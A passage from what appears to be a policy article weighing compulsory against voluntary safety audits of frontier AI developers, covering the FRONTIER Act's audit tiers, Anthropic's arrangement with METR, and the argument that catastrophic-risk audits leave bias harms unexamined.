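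Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, and Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT disagree about whether legal requirements make audits better or worse. Bauer-Kahan thinks companies may commission tests just to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that a company complying with a legal requirement tends to do the least it can, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Each is probably right about some developers. Anthropic gave METR far more access than the law required, and might have offered less under a compulsory yearly audit. But Anthropic can end that arrangement, and a developer with no interest in outside scrutiny will never start one.

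The kind of audit matters as much as whether it is compulsory. If an audit only checks whether a company follows its own framework, the company can pass more easily by promising less. Illinois's approach and the FRONTIER Act's lower tier both have this weakness. Audits under the Act's upper tier assess whether the safety measures are good enough, so a developer could not pass merely by keeping modest promises. Legislators can make minimal compliance more useful by raising the minimum, but they can't force a company to volunteer information that nobody thought to request.

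CDT's strongest objection is that the audits' scope is too narrow. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover more than catastrophes, but discrimination is not one of their four headings, and the bills are narrower still. Supporters could reply that the definition of catastrophic risk is at least clear, and that other laws can handle other harms. The FRONTIER Act would let states keep enforcing civil rights and privacy laws against businesses that use AI. The ban on state audit rules also applies only to catastrophic risk, so a state could still require audits for bias. But those audits would need criteria and auditors, and most of the money and talent is going into audits of catastrophic risk. A licensed IVO could correctly report that a developer had controlled its catastrophic risks while the same model was helping employers reject qualified applicants because of their race.
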